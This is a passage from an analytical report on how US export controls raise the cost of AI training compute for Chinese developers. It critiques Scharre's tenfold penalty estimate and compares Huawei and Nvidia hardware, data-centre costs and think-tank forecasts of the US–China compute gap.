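Scharre describes the penalty as twofold at first, nearly fourfold in 2024, fivefold in 2025 and roughly tenfold in 2027. He also writes that a $1.5 billion training run in 2026 would cost a restricted developer over $10 billion. All of these figures match the table.

Both developers train the same model, so the tenfold penalty doesn't depend on how fast training runs grow. It depends on the cut-off year and the hardware doubling time, and the range for the doubling time alone gives a 2027 penalty of about 5 to 21 times. Compute growth affects only the dollar columns. The restricted developer doesn't benefit from better hardware, so its costs double every 7.0 months, as fast as compute.

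This distinction matters for Scharre's conclusion that export controls would quickly price restricted developers out of frontier AI. He estimates that a large private company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year, and he marks $20 billion on his charts. In the table, a restricted developer's costs pass $20 billion around the middle of 2026, about two and a half years before an unrestricted developer's do.

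Scharre also has a projection in which cost growth slows as runs become more expensive, and a frontier run costs $1.2 billion in 2027. The same tenfold penalty would raise that to about $12 billion, still under the $20 billion mark. He uses this slower growth for his main projections of future compute but not for restricted developers. If he had applied it to them, the penalty would have been the same, but the conclusion that they would soon be priced out would have looked much weaker.

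### Why the cut-off year is 2020

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and the October 2022 rule set its limits low enough to cover that chip. Commerce Department officials said at the time that they would keep the limits fixed as chips improved. Scharre therefore assumes that a restricted developer is limited to 2020 hardware and that its disadvantage grows every year. The US government abandoned the fixed limits for some chips in January 2026, when it made the H200 eligible for case-by-case review.

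The captions of two of Scharre's figures give the cut-off as 2022 rather than 2020. This is almost certainly a slip, perhaps from giving the year of the rule in place of the year of the chip. His restricted developer pays about $100 million in 2022 for a run that costs others $50 million, which is what a 2020 cut-off implies. With a 2022 cut-off, the two costs would be equal in 2022 and the penalty in 2027 would be about fivefold.

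Even a 2020 cut-off only approximates what the rules allowed. The A100 was itself banned, so a Chinese company that obeyed the rules had to buy something weaker. The H20 has about half the A100's arithmetic speed, so at the same price per chip, computation would cost twice as much. But Nvidia could sell the much faster H800 until the October 2023 rule, and Scharre cites a report that Chinese companies had bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s. For companies that got many H800s, the effective cut-off was closer to 2022.

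A doubling every 2.1 years also describes chips rather poorly over short periods. Lohn and Musser found that at Google Cloud's prices, Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 from three years earlier, while the trend would predict 2.7 times as many. Most of the improvement came from less precise arithmetic, which let Nvidia's newest processors train models two to three times as fast as in 2017.

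Newer data from Epoch AI allow a check on the penalty itself. They compare chips by performance per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. In the first quarter of 2023, the A100 scored 0.63 and the H100 and H200 together scored 0.80, so A100 buyers paid about 1.3 times as much for the same performance. Scharre's formula gives a penalty of 2.7 times for the start of that year.

The gap then widened unevenly. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the whole period, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The spending-weighted average was about 0.92 in early 2023. At 49% annual growth, it would reach 4.5 in early 2027, about seven times the A100's 0.63. This extrapolation is rough, and a frontier developer might get better price-performance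 than the average buyer. But it suggests that Scharre's tenfold figure is about right, or somewhat high, for a buyer who can get nothing better than A100s at their 2023 price.

### Assumptions that raise the estimate

The projection assumes that export controls are perfectly effective. Scharre knew they were not, and thought their immediate effect was probably marginal. He lists smuggling, renting computing capacity through the cloud, and restructuring companies so that they no longer count as Chinese as ways around the controls. Chinese companies also owned A100s bought before the rule. Each of these routes gives a restricted developer newer or cheaper hardware than the formula assumes. At a 2.1-year doubling time, access to chips that are 2.1 years newer halves the penalty.

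Scharre also assumes that China's own chips never improve on the 2020 level. By the time he wrote, Huawei had released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. He mentions this but doubts that China could make such chips cheaply and in large numbers. He expects Chinese progress to narrow the cost gap somewhat, but he does not include that progress in the projection.

The formula also assumes that the price of old computation stays at its 2020 level, so that an A100 would sell for as much in 2027 as it did at launch. In an open market old chips lose value, because nobody will pay more for them than for the same amount of computing on new ones. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* depreciates hardware on this principle, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and about a tenth after seven.

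If a Chinese developer could buy seven-year-old A100s at a tenth of their original price, the tenfold penalty on hardware would disappear, leaving only the cost of the extra electricity, space and networking. The penalty therefore depends on old chips staying expensive in China while they get cheap elsewhere. That is plausible if controls cut China off from the international market, since scarcity can even push prices up, as it did for H200 servers in 2026. It is less plausible if large numbers of used chips reach China anyway.

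### Assumptions that lower it

Scharre assumes that a restricted developer can make up for worse chips by using more of them for longer. He calls this assumption naive, and it implies very large numbers of chips. His frontier run in 2027 needs 8.0 × 10^27 operations. Lohn and Musser cite an experiment in which A100s sustained 163 trillion operations per second each while training a large model. At that speed, the 2027 run would take about 5.7 million A100s for 100 days, or nearly 1.6 million for a full year. By comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, according to leaked details that Scharre cites, and Nvidia expected to ship about 550,000 H100s to all its customers in 2023.

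A developer that buys millions of chips must also make them work together on one model. Lohn and Musser describe how Nvidia and Microsoft did this for Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters. The model was too large for a single processor, so the developers spread each copy across 280 GPUs and ran eight copies at once on different parts of the data. At a large enough scale, traffic between processors takes up a significant share of the time. Lohn and Musser considered this traffic arguably the main obstacle to training larger models. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them, so it runs into this problem sooner than an unrestricted developer.

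Scharre notes that the slower links of the A800 and H800 add to this problem, and that longer runs slow research because developers wait longer to learn from each attempt. The price of a single run doesn't reflect this delay.

The true penalty is also higher than the estimate because of number formats. According to a footnote in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, the 2.1-year doubling time measures improvement in 32-bit arithmetic. It therefore leaves out one-time gains from switching to less precise formats. The largest of these, from switching from ordinary 32-bit to specialised 16-bit arithmetic, made chips about ten times faster, according to Epoch AI. That gain doesn't affect the comparison because the A100 already has fast 16-bit circuits. But the A100 lacks the H100's 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, an advantage the 32-bit trend doesn't include.

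### Whether the estimate can be an upper bound

Scharre calls the projection "an upper bound on cost for hardware-restricted actors". A few sentences later he writes that it probably underestimates the engineering difficulty. These statements seem to contradict each other, but they concern different parts of the cost. The total penalty is roughly a product:

penalty = h × u

Here h is how much more the restricted developer pays for the same peak computing speed, and u is the unrestricted developer's utilisation divided by the restricted developer's. If the unrestricted developer runs its chips at 40% of their peak speed and the restricted developer runs its chips at 25%, u is 1.6. Scharre calculates h for the worst case and sets u to 1, which assumes that huge numbers of old chips are as easy to keep busy as fewer new ones.

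Both of Scharre's statements can be true in the real world, where export controls leak. Suppose a Chinese developer in 2027 has hardware equivalent to a 2022 cut-off, so that h is about 5. Its utilisation would have to fall to half that of its American rivals before the total penalty reached ten. If utilisation falls by less than that, ten remains a valid upper bound, even though Scharre ignored the added cost of lower utilisation.

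The two claims can't both be true of the scenario he models. If controls are perfect and Chinese chips don't improve, his formula already gives an h of 10, and any loss of utilisation raises the total penalty above that. With u at 1.6, the penalty would be 16, so ten is closer to a lower bound in that scenario. Even h could be higher, since a company that obeys the rules can't buy an A100 and newer chips have the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

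Which description fits better depends on how well the controls work. Chinese companies have bought H800s, rented American chips abroad and obtained others through smugglers. For the leading companies, the overstatement in h therefore probably outweighs the understatement in u, and ten looks too high as an estimate of their cost penalty. For a developer without these options, ten could easily be too low. Beyond some number of chips, a cost ratio isn't very informative, because a developer who can't get 5.7 million A100s to work together can't train the model at any price. Scharre accepts this in principle, writing that restricted developers won't overcome every hurdle by paying more for compute.

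## What a unit of computing costs in each country

Scharre's tenfold penalty applies to a developer who can buy nothing newer than 2020 chips. Estimates based on the hardware Chinese companies could buy in 2025 and 2026 are much lower, putting the cost of computation at 1.3 to about 4.5 times the American level. Some compare two chips and others compare whole data centres, but most of the spread comes from differences in how chip speed is measured and what chip price is assumed.

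### Price per operation for single chips

Huawei planned to release its most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's B300 in a long report on Huawei's plans, which Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise. There is no authoritative price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for the B300. It then divides each chip's peak 4-bit speed by its price:

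B300: 13.5 × 10^15 ÷ $40,000 = 3.4 × 10^11 operations per second per dollar

950DT: 2 × 10^15 ÷ $20,000 = 1.0 × 10^11 operations per second per dollar

On this measure, computation on the Huawei chip costs 3.4 times as much as on the B300. The B300 has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4, but at their prices both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar.

The right measure for frontier training is 8-bit speed, because most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database. Bandwidth and 4-bit speed matter more for running finished models. At 8 bits, the 950DT does 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* counts 58,300 B300s as 147,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each, which puts the B300 at about 5 × 10^15. The B300 is five times as fast at twice the price, so the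 penalty is 2.5. The gap is wider at 4 bits because halving the precision makes the B300 2.7 times as fast but only doubles the 950DT's speed.

An earlier comparison, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), used 16-bit arithmetic and found that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered as much speed per dollar as the H100 when both came out in 2022. By 2025, Huawei's best chip, the 910C, offered 29 billion operations per second per dollar, while Nvidia's B200 offered 64 billion. The table gives the cost penalty for all three pairs. A figure below 1 means the Chinese chip is cheaper.

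| Chips compared | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and H100 (2022) | 1.0 | – | – | 0.75 |
| Ascend 910C and B200 (2025) | 2.2 | about 4.5 | – | 1.8 |
| Ascend 950DT and B300 (2026) | – | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The 8-bit figure for the 910C is so high because the chip has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and must do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed. Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, has native 8-bit support, so Huawei has narrowed the price-performance gap since 2025 for developers who train in 8-bit. However, the 950DT does only about a third more 8-bit work per second than the 910C.

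All these figures depend on prices that nobody outside the companies knows well. The 950DT would have to sell for $8,000 to match the B300's cost per unit of 8-bit computation. At $30,000, the same computation would cost 3.75 times as much as on the B300. Even the H100's launch price is uncertain. Blablová and Rahman use $44,000, while Epoch AI's later overview gives $34,000. At the lower price, the H100 would have offered about a quarter more computation per dollar than the 910B, instead of the same amount.

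### Huawei's larger systems and the 60% estimate

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts its 16-bit speed at 300 × 10^15 operations per second, almost double that of the Nvidia rack. The Huawei system also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the bandwidth, but draws 4.1 times the power.

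Some of the extra cost comes from the CloudMatrix's 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar design for 256 H100s in 2022, then dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. ChinaTalk prices a CloudMatrix at about $8 million and the Nvidia rack at $2.6 million. Huawei's customers pay three times as much for almost twice the speed, or about 1.7 times as much per unit of computing.

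That is close to an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2025 it "tentatively" estimated that compute costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without sanctions. It shows no calculation. The closest support is a footnote about the CloudMatrix, where the Project says that Huawei needs around twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's compute and bandwidth. It thinks this might double the manufacturing cost.

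The claim about wafer area is roughly right. Each 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI, so 384 chips use about 510,000 mm² of silicon. The Nvidia rack has 144 dies of at most 850 mm², or about 122,000 mm². Huawei's system therefore uses 4.2 times as much silicon for just under twice the speed, or between 2 and 2.5 times as much per operation. The claim about memory is also fairly accurate, since the CloudMatrix has 1.7 times as much memory for each unit of bandwidth.

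But getting from a doubled manufacturing cost to 60% requires further assumptions about everything else a buyer pays for. The 60% could also come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, in which Dean (2025) estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000 on servers for each H100-equivalent they added in 2024, and projected $22,000 to $23,000 for 2025. A buyer still paying the 2024 amount in 2025 would pay 60% to 70% more than these companies. The AI Futures Project doesn't say that it reasoned this way, and the match may be a coincidence.

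The 60% figure is also an average over everything Chinese companies were buying, which was mostly Nvidia hardware. According to estimates that Blablová and Rahman cite, about one million Nvidia chips entered China legally in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide for a developer who has only Huawei hardware.

A penalty of 1.6 fits fairly well with the Project's other numbers. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, so with that penalty American companies would have bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year (4 × 1.6). The Project estimated that the US already had 5 times as much compute as China (75% of the world's advanced chips against 15%) and expected that ratio to stay about the same through 2027. If the spending and penalty figures were both right, the ratio should have risen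 a little, whereas a penalty of 1.25 would have kept it constant.

### A 400-megawatt data centre in both countries

ChinaTalk extends the comparison to everything a data centre needs over three years. It fixes the power supply at 400 megawatts, the size of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and asks how much computing each country could fit into it. Cooling and other overheads take a tenth of the power, and ordinary processors and storage take 48 megawatts:

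400 ÷ 1.11 − 48 = 312 megawatts for AI hardware

An Nvidia rack draws 145 kilowatts and a CloudMatrix about 600, so an American operator can power 2,154 Nvidia racks and a Chinese operator 520 CloudMatrix systems. In ChinaTalk's third case, the Chinese operator buys servers with eight H200s each. ChinaTalk assumes each server costs $450,000 and adds about $550 million for switches and cables.

ChinaTalk uses what it calls usable speed instead of peak speed. Usable speed is each system's memory bandwidth multiplied by 200 operations per byte, a typical value for large training runs. ChinaTalk doesn't give a final ratio, but its figures are enough to calculate one.

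| | US, GB200 NVL72 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity, three years | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff, three years | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
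| Usable 16-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per 10^15 operations per second | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |
| Cost penalty | 1 | 1.3 | 1.75 |

ChinaTalk's totals show a Chinese data centre with H200s nearly matching an American one in total computing but costing $6 billion more to build and run. This contradicts ChinaTalk's conclusion that the two would have a similar speed per dollar. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the premium for a Chinese supercomputer built with H200s at roughly 50%, which is closer to what ChinaTalk's totals imply than to its conclusion.

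The method also favours the H200. It multiplies every system's bandwidth by 200, so the ratios in the last row are ratios of bandwidth per dollar. For the H200, this gives 960 × 10^12 operations per second, or 97% of its peak 16-bit speed, which no real training run achieves. ChinaTalk seems to have missed this because it took the peak to be twice as high. Chip makers often quote a doubled figure that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

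Dividing the same totals by peak 16-bit speed gives a penalty of 1.5 for the CloudMatrix and 2.4 for the H200. Training in 8-bit doubles the speed of both Nvidia systems but does not speed up the CloudMatrix, so the CloudMatrix's penalty rises to 3.0 while the H200's stays at 2.4. The better choice for a Chinese developer therefore depends on whether it trains in 8-bit.

Cheap land, labour and power in China make very little difference to the cost of computing. Construction costs 40% less per megawatt there ($6 million against $10 million), but the CloudMatrix needs so much power that construction costs slightly more per unit of usable speed than in the United States. Electricity also costs slightly more per unit of usable speed, even though China pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) studied where democracies could build data centres and also found that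 labour and land have a small effect on costs, because most of the money goes on computing equipment that is priced similarly worldwide. Export controls make China an exception to that similar pricing, so the comparison depends mainly on hardware prices.

ChinaTalk's hardware prices are probably too low. One reader pointed out that its American site works out at $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive usually cites $40 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI puts servers and networks alone at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, they would cost $9.4 billion for this site instead of $5.6 billion.

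The effect on the penalty depends on what the missing $3.8 billion would buy. If Nvidia's racks cost more than ChinaTalk assumed, the American site becomes slightly more expensive per unit of usable speed than the CloudMatrix one. If the money goes on storage, ordinary servers and long-distance networking, the penalty rises to about 1.5, because the Chinese site needs them too and has half as much computing to spread their cost over. The second case seems more likely, since ChinaTalk leaves out the price of the ordinary servers and of networking between Nvidia racks.

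The H200 column uses a price of $450,000 per server, which is out of date. In October 2026, the asking price in mainland China was about $850,000. At that price, the site would cost about $28 billion, and its penalty on ChinaTalk's measure would be 3.0 instead of 1.75.

### What the costs at Horinger measure

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, seems to offer a check from a real site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling towers and chillers on each building and calculated how much heat these could remove, which let them infer how much power the computers inside could use. They then used sales records to infer which chips Huawei had available when each building opened.

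Three buildings at Huawei's Horinger site are estimated to have been running by August 2026, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these chips provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent.

Meta's site at Aiken is close to Horinger in size and date. Before it expanded in November 2026, it had B300s equivalent to 78,000 H100s at a cost of $2.6 billion, or $33,000 per H100-equivalent. The penalty at Horinger would be 2.4 relative to Aiken.

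These are not observed costs, however. Epoch AI multiplies the power of every site by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the country, the hardware or the date. It defends this on the grounds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. The cost per unit is therefore just a measure of energy use:

cost per H100-equivalent = $38,000 per kilowatt × kilowatts per H100-equivalent

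Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 2.4 times Aiken's 0.88, and this ratio is the same as the cost penalty. The cost per H100-equivalent also differs among American sites. It is $27,000 at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's chips, and $48,000 at the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The $79,000 figure is not evidence of what Huawei paid.

A rough correction using ChinaTalk's prices lowers the penalty from 2.4 to just under 2. Horinger's chips would fill about 290 CloudMatrix systems, costing $2.3 billion. Construction at $6 million per megawatt, with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, adds $1.4 billion, for a total of $3.8 billion, or about $47,000 per H100-equivalent. The same method gives about $25,000 for Aiken, if a B300 costs as much as each chip in the GB200 rack.

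| Horinger | H100-equivalents | Power | Epoch AI's cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | $79,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 MW | $8.2 billion | $79,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | $13.3 billion | $94,000 |
| Last building alone | 37,000 | 135 MW | $5.1 billion | $138,000 |

Epoch AI projects that the cost per unit will rise by 2028, even though chips are supposed to be getting cheaper. The whole increase comes from the last building, which Epoch AI expects to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each 950DT accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts, compared with 1.5 for each chip there now, so it costs more at the flat rate per kilowatt. Yet it counts as only half an H100, compared with 0.76 for a 910C.

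The 910C's rating is this high because Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI normally rates chips by 8-bit speed, but the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The 16-bit comparison is fair for a developer who trains in 16-bit, but in 8-bit training the 910C would be worth only 0.38 of an H100. The present site would then amount to about 41,000 H100-equivalents at nearly $160,000 each, and the new building would be cheaper, at $138,000 each. The projected rise in cost therefore comes from the conversion between number formats, not from Huawei's hardware becoming worse value.

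### Utilisation, profit and subsidies

Peak speeds overstate the relative performance of chips that reach a smaller share of their peak in practice. Epoch AI expects these to be Huawei's chips because the company's software is less mature, but there is little evidence on this. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 reached 70% to 75% of its peak 16-bit speed on large matrix multiplications. They also cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the 910C delivers about 60% of the H100's performance. They take this as 60% of the H100's peak, which would mean that the 910C reaches almost 80% of its own peak, a larger share than the H100 does.

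It seems more natural to read DeepSeek's figure as a comparison of measured speeds. In that case, the 910C reaches about 58% of its peak, and the difference in utilisation raises the penalty by a factor of 1.25. Applying that factor to the 8-bit comparison between the 950DT and the B300 would raise the penalty from 2.5 to about 3. That is a reasonable central figure for a developer who trains in 8-bit on Huawei's newest chips, though the test covered an older chip and single operations rather than a whole training run.

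Nvidia's large profit has the opposite effect, because it raises the American prices against which a Chinese developer's costs are compared. This effect can be large. Dean estimates that Google, which designs its own chips, spent $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024, while Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $39,000. Microsoft's cost was about 77% higher, a larger difference than the 60% that the AI Futures Project estimated for sanctions. Dean expected most of the difference to disappear in 2025, with Google at $20,000 and Microsoft at $23,000.

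A lower profit margin also explains how Huawei can use more than twice the silicon without charging more than twice the price. Suppose Nvidia keeps 75% of a chip's price after manufacturing costs and Huawei keeps 50%. A Huawei chip that costs twice as much to make would then sell for the same price as Nvidia's.

Huawei seems to have room for such a choice. Each 910C needs two dies, and a wafer holds about 80. SMIC reportedly gets fewer than half of its 7 nm chips to work, compared with 90% at TSMC. If half worked, a wafer would supply 20 910Cs. At $10,000 per wafer, roughly TSMC's price for 7 nm, the silicon in each chip would cost about $500. SMIC surely charges more, but even three times as much would be a small part of the roughly $26,000 that Blablová and Rahman's figures imply for a 910C. High-bandwidth memory would add about $1,900 at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very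 conservative price for smuggled memory. Packaging, testing and design would add further costs. Low yields therefore probably limit how many chips Huawei can sell more than they raise the price of each one.

Subsidies make Chinese prices even harder to interpret. Blablová and Rahman write that SMIC's low yields make its chips much less viable commercially and that the state has to carry part of the burden. A subsidy lowers the cost penalty for the developer who buys the chip, but not for the country, because taxpayers cover the difference. The estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use prices that buyers pay or might pay, so they measure the developer's penalty. The national cost matters more to whether China can afford to keep up, and it is higher by an unknown amount.

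### Memory and server prices in 2026

Most of these price assumptions date from before or during a severe memory shortage. Epoch AI reports that rising memory costs and limited supply have led Nvidia to cut the memory planned for its next flagship chip, the Rubin Ultra. The chip was initially reported to have 1,000 gigabytes, but Nvidia has since considered versions with as little as 192. Epoch AI doesn't say how much memory prices have risen.

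A rise in memory prices that affects everyone equally would hardly change the cost penalty. The B300 costs $40,000 and has 288 gigabytes of memory, while the 950DT costs $20,000 and has 144, so memory is the same share of both prices. If memory went from $15 to $30 per gigabyte and the makers passed this on, both chips would cost 11% more. The penalty at 8 bits would still be 2.5, but the gap in dollars would grow by 11%.

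However, Chinese chip makers may not face the same increase. Huawei built many of its chips with foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the December 2024 restriction. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers who are only starting to make it in quantity. Memory from either source could cost more than Nvidia pays. If the price of Huawei's memory doubled while Nvidia's stayed the same, the penalty would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8.

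The price of H200 servers in China tripled in the year to October 2026, and the factors above explain little of the increase. The eight H200s in a server carry about 1,100 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If that memory had tripled in price from $15 per gigabyte, the server would cost about $34,000 more, plus any increase for its ordinary memory. The asking price rose by more than $500,000. Sellers could charge that much because Washington and Beijing were both restricting supply, and most of what a Chinese buyer now pays for H200s is due to that scarcity.

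## Forecasts for different export rules

The US government keeps changing the export rules that affect how much computing Chinese developers can buy and what they pay for it. In late 2025, analysts at two American think tanks compared a ban on AI chip exports to China with scenarios allowing sales of several Nvidia chips. Their forecasts for 2026 ranged from the United States acquiring 49 times as much new computing power as China to it acquiring slightly less than China. The forecasts differ mostly because of how many chips reach China, and fairly little because of what each chip costs to use.

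### Nine scenarios for Blackwell sales

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The chip was essentially half a B300, with one processor die instead of two, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of eight, and about half the price. The administration rejected the sales a month later. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), had estimated how they would affect the compute gap. It converted every chip into B300 equivalents using total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the export rules.

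IFP doesn't print a formula, but this one reproduces all nine of its results:

compute gap = 0.75 × (6.89 − k × X) ÷ (0.167 + X)

Here 6.89 million B300-equivalents is the 2026 output of American chip designers, 0.167 million is China's own output, and X is the number of American chips that reach China, in millions of B300-equivalents. American customers get 75% of the chips that don't go to China, and partner countries get the rest. If manufacturers can expand to serve China, k is 0. If their capacity is fixed, k is 1, and every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers.

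The table also includes a second IFP study, on Nvidia's older H200. Its ranges run from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China | Compute gap if supply expands | Compute gap if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, 4% of US output smuggled | 276,000 B300-equivalents | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A sales, conservative | 2.3 million B30As | 4.0 | 3.3 |
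| B30A sales, baseline | 3.9 million B30As | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Sales by all US chip companies | Equivalent of 6.2 million B30As | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Ban, no smuggling (H200 study) | None | 21–49 | 21–49 |
| H200 sales, smallest volume | About 2.0 million H200s | 4.0–6.7 | – |
| H200 sales, largest volume | About 5.5 million H200s | – | 1.3–2.1 |

In the conservative scenario, China gets 26% of Nvidia's planned output, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The baseline raises this to 45%, based on an analogy with 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chip-making equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The most aggressive scenario applies 45% to the whole American industry. IFP's text gives 31% for one version of this scenario, but only 45% produces the stated result.

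Smuggling alone cuts the gap from 31 to less than 12. IFP bases its 4% on an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Chinese output is so small in this forecast that the smuggled chips exceed it by more than half. A poorly enforced ban is therefore much closer to the conservative sales scenario than the headline figures of 31 and 4 suggest.

The 31-fold gap under a perfect ban is also sensitive to growth. IFP assumes that the installed stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold in 2026. If the stock only doubled, the gap would be about 24-fold. The gap in the conservative sales scenario would barely change, from 4.0-fold to 3.8-fold, because that scenario defines China's purchases as a share of Nvidia's output.

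The sales scenarios assume that China would spend heavily. In the conservative one, the chips alone would cost about $51 billion at IFP's price of $22,500 per B30A. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. With that spending ratio and a cost penalty of 1.24, the compute gap would be nearly ninefold, even with unlimited B30A sales. McGuire argues that Chinese spending is low mainly because the chips aren't available. This is partly supported by later orders from three Chinese companies, which in 2026 ordered much weaker Nvidia graphics cards worth more than $35 billion at list prices. The conservative scenario therefore looks possible, but the aggressive ones would require more spending than anyone in China has shown.

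### What a cluster of each chip would cost

IFP estimates that a cluster of B30As would cost 24% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. It splits the cost of a B300 cluster into servers (71%), networking between them (19%) and energy (10%), and scales each part:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

A buyer using B30A servers instead of B300 servers needs twice as many, each at 55% of the price, so the servers cost 1.1 times as much in total. Networking costs double because there are twice as many machines to connect, and this accounts for most of the penalty. The 55% is a guess based on the prices of H200 and H20 servers. If the price ratio between B30A and B300 servers were the same as between the chips, the penalty would be only about 1.06.

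IFP published its H200 study, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), on 7 December, the day before President Trump agreed to the sales. The study uses the same method, but with cloud rental prices instead of purchase prices, and also lists inputs for two older chips. The penalties below follow from those inputs.

| Cluster matched to B300s | Servers needed per B300 server | Cost penalty |
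|---|---|---|
| H200, both in 8-bit | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| H200 in 8-bit, B300 in 4-bit | 6.75 | 4.4 |
| A100 in 16-bit, B300 in 8-bit | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| V100 in 16-bit, B300 in 8-bit | 36 | 10 |

IFP lists the A100 server at 5 × 10^15 operations per second, twice what eight A100s can do in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This appears to be a mistake, so the A100 row uses the lower speed. The penalty is then 6.1, close to Scharre's projection of about 7 for the end of 2025. But half of that penalty comes from the B300's 8-bit arithmetic, and Scharre's hardware trend left out such gains. The V100, from 2017, is the only chip in the table that needs no export licence. Its tenfold penalty is mostly the cost of networking 36 servers instead of one. The method probably overstates this cost, because it prices each server's networking equipment as if it were new.

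The H200 also looks cheaper at rental prices than at purchase prices. An H200 server rented for 55% as much as a B300 server, but cost about 85% as much to buy, based on the purchase prices in IFP's two studies. Using purchase prices raises the H200's penalty from 1.5 to 1.9. A Chinese company building its own cluster would have faced the higher penalty.

### H200 sales and the 2028 claim

With no exports and no smuggling, IFP puts the compute gap at 21 if everyone computes in 8-bit and 49 if American companies make full use of 4-bit. Both figures follow from the earlier 31. The B300's TPP includes its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. Without that, each Chinese chip is worth 1.5 times as many B300s, and the gap falls to 21. If 4-bit becomes useful, the 70% of American computing power that IFP counts as supporting it triples in speed, which multiplies the 8-bit gap by 2.4, to 49.

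For the sales scenarios, IFP assumes that China spends as much on H200s as it would have on B30As but gets 70% of the computing power. The H200 numbers in the first table follow from this assumption. The study reports its results inconsistently. Its summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2, while the main text gives 4.0 to 1.3 and then 6.7 to 2.1. The main text attributes the lower range to heavy use of 4-bit arithmetic. This must be backwards, because only American companies would gain much from 4-bit arithmetic.

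Comparing these results with the gap of 21 to 49 under a ban overstates the effect of sales. IFP assumes that China keeps smuggling Blackwell chips while it buys H200s legally, but the 21 to 49 range assumes no smuggling. If the same 276,000 B300-equivalents are smuggled in under a ban, the gap is about 10 in 8-bit and 12 in 4-bit. The smallest volume of H200 sales then roughly halves the gap, to between 4.0 and 6.7.

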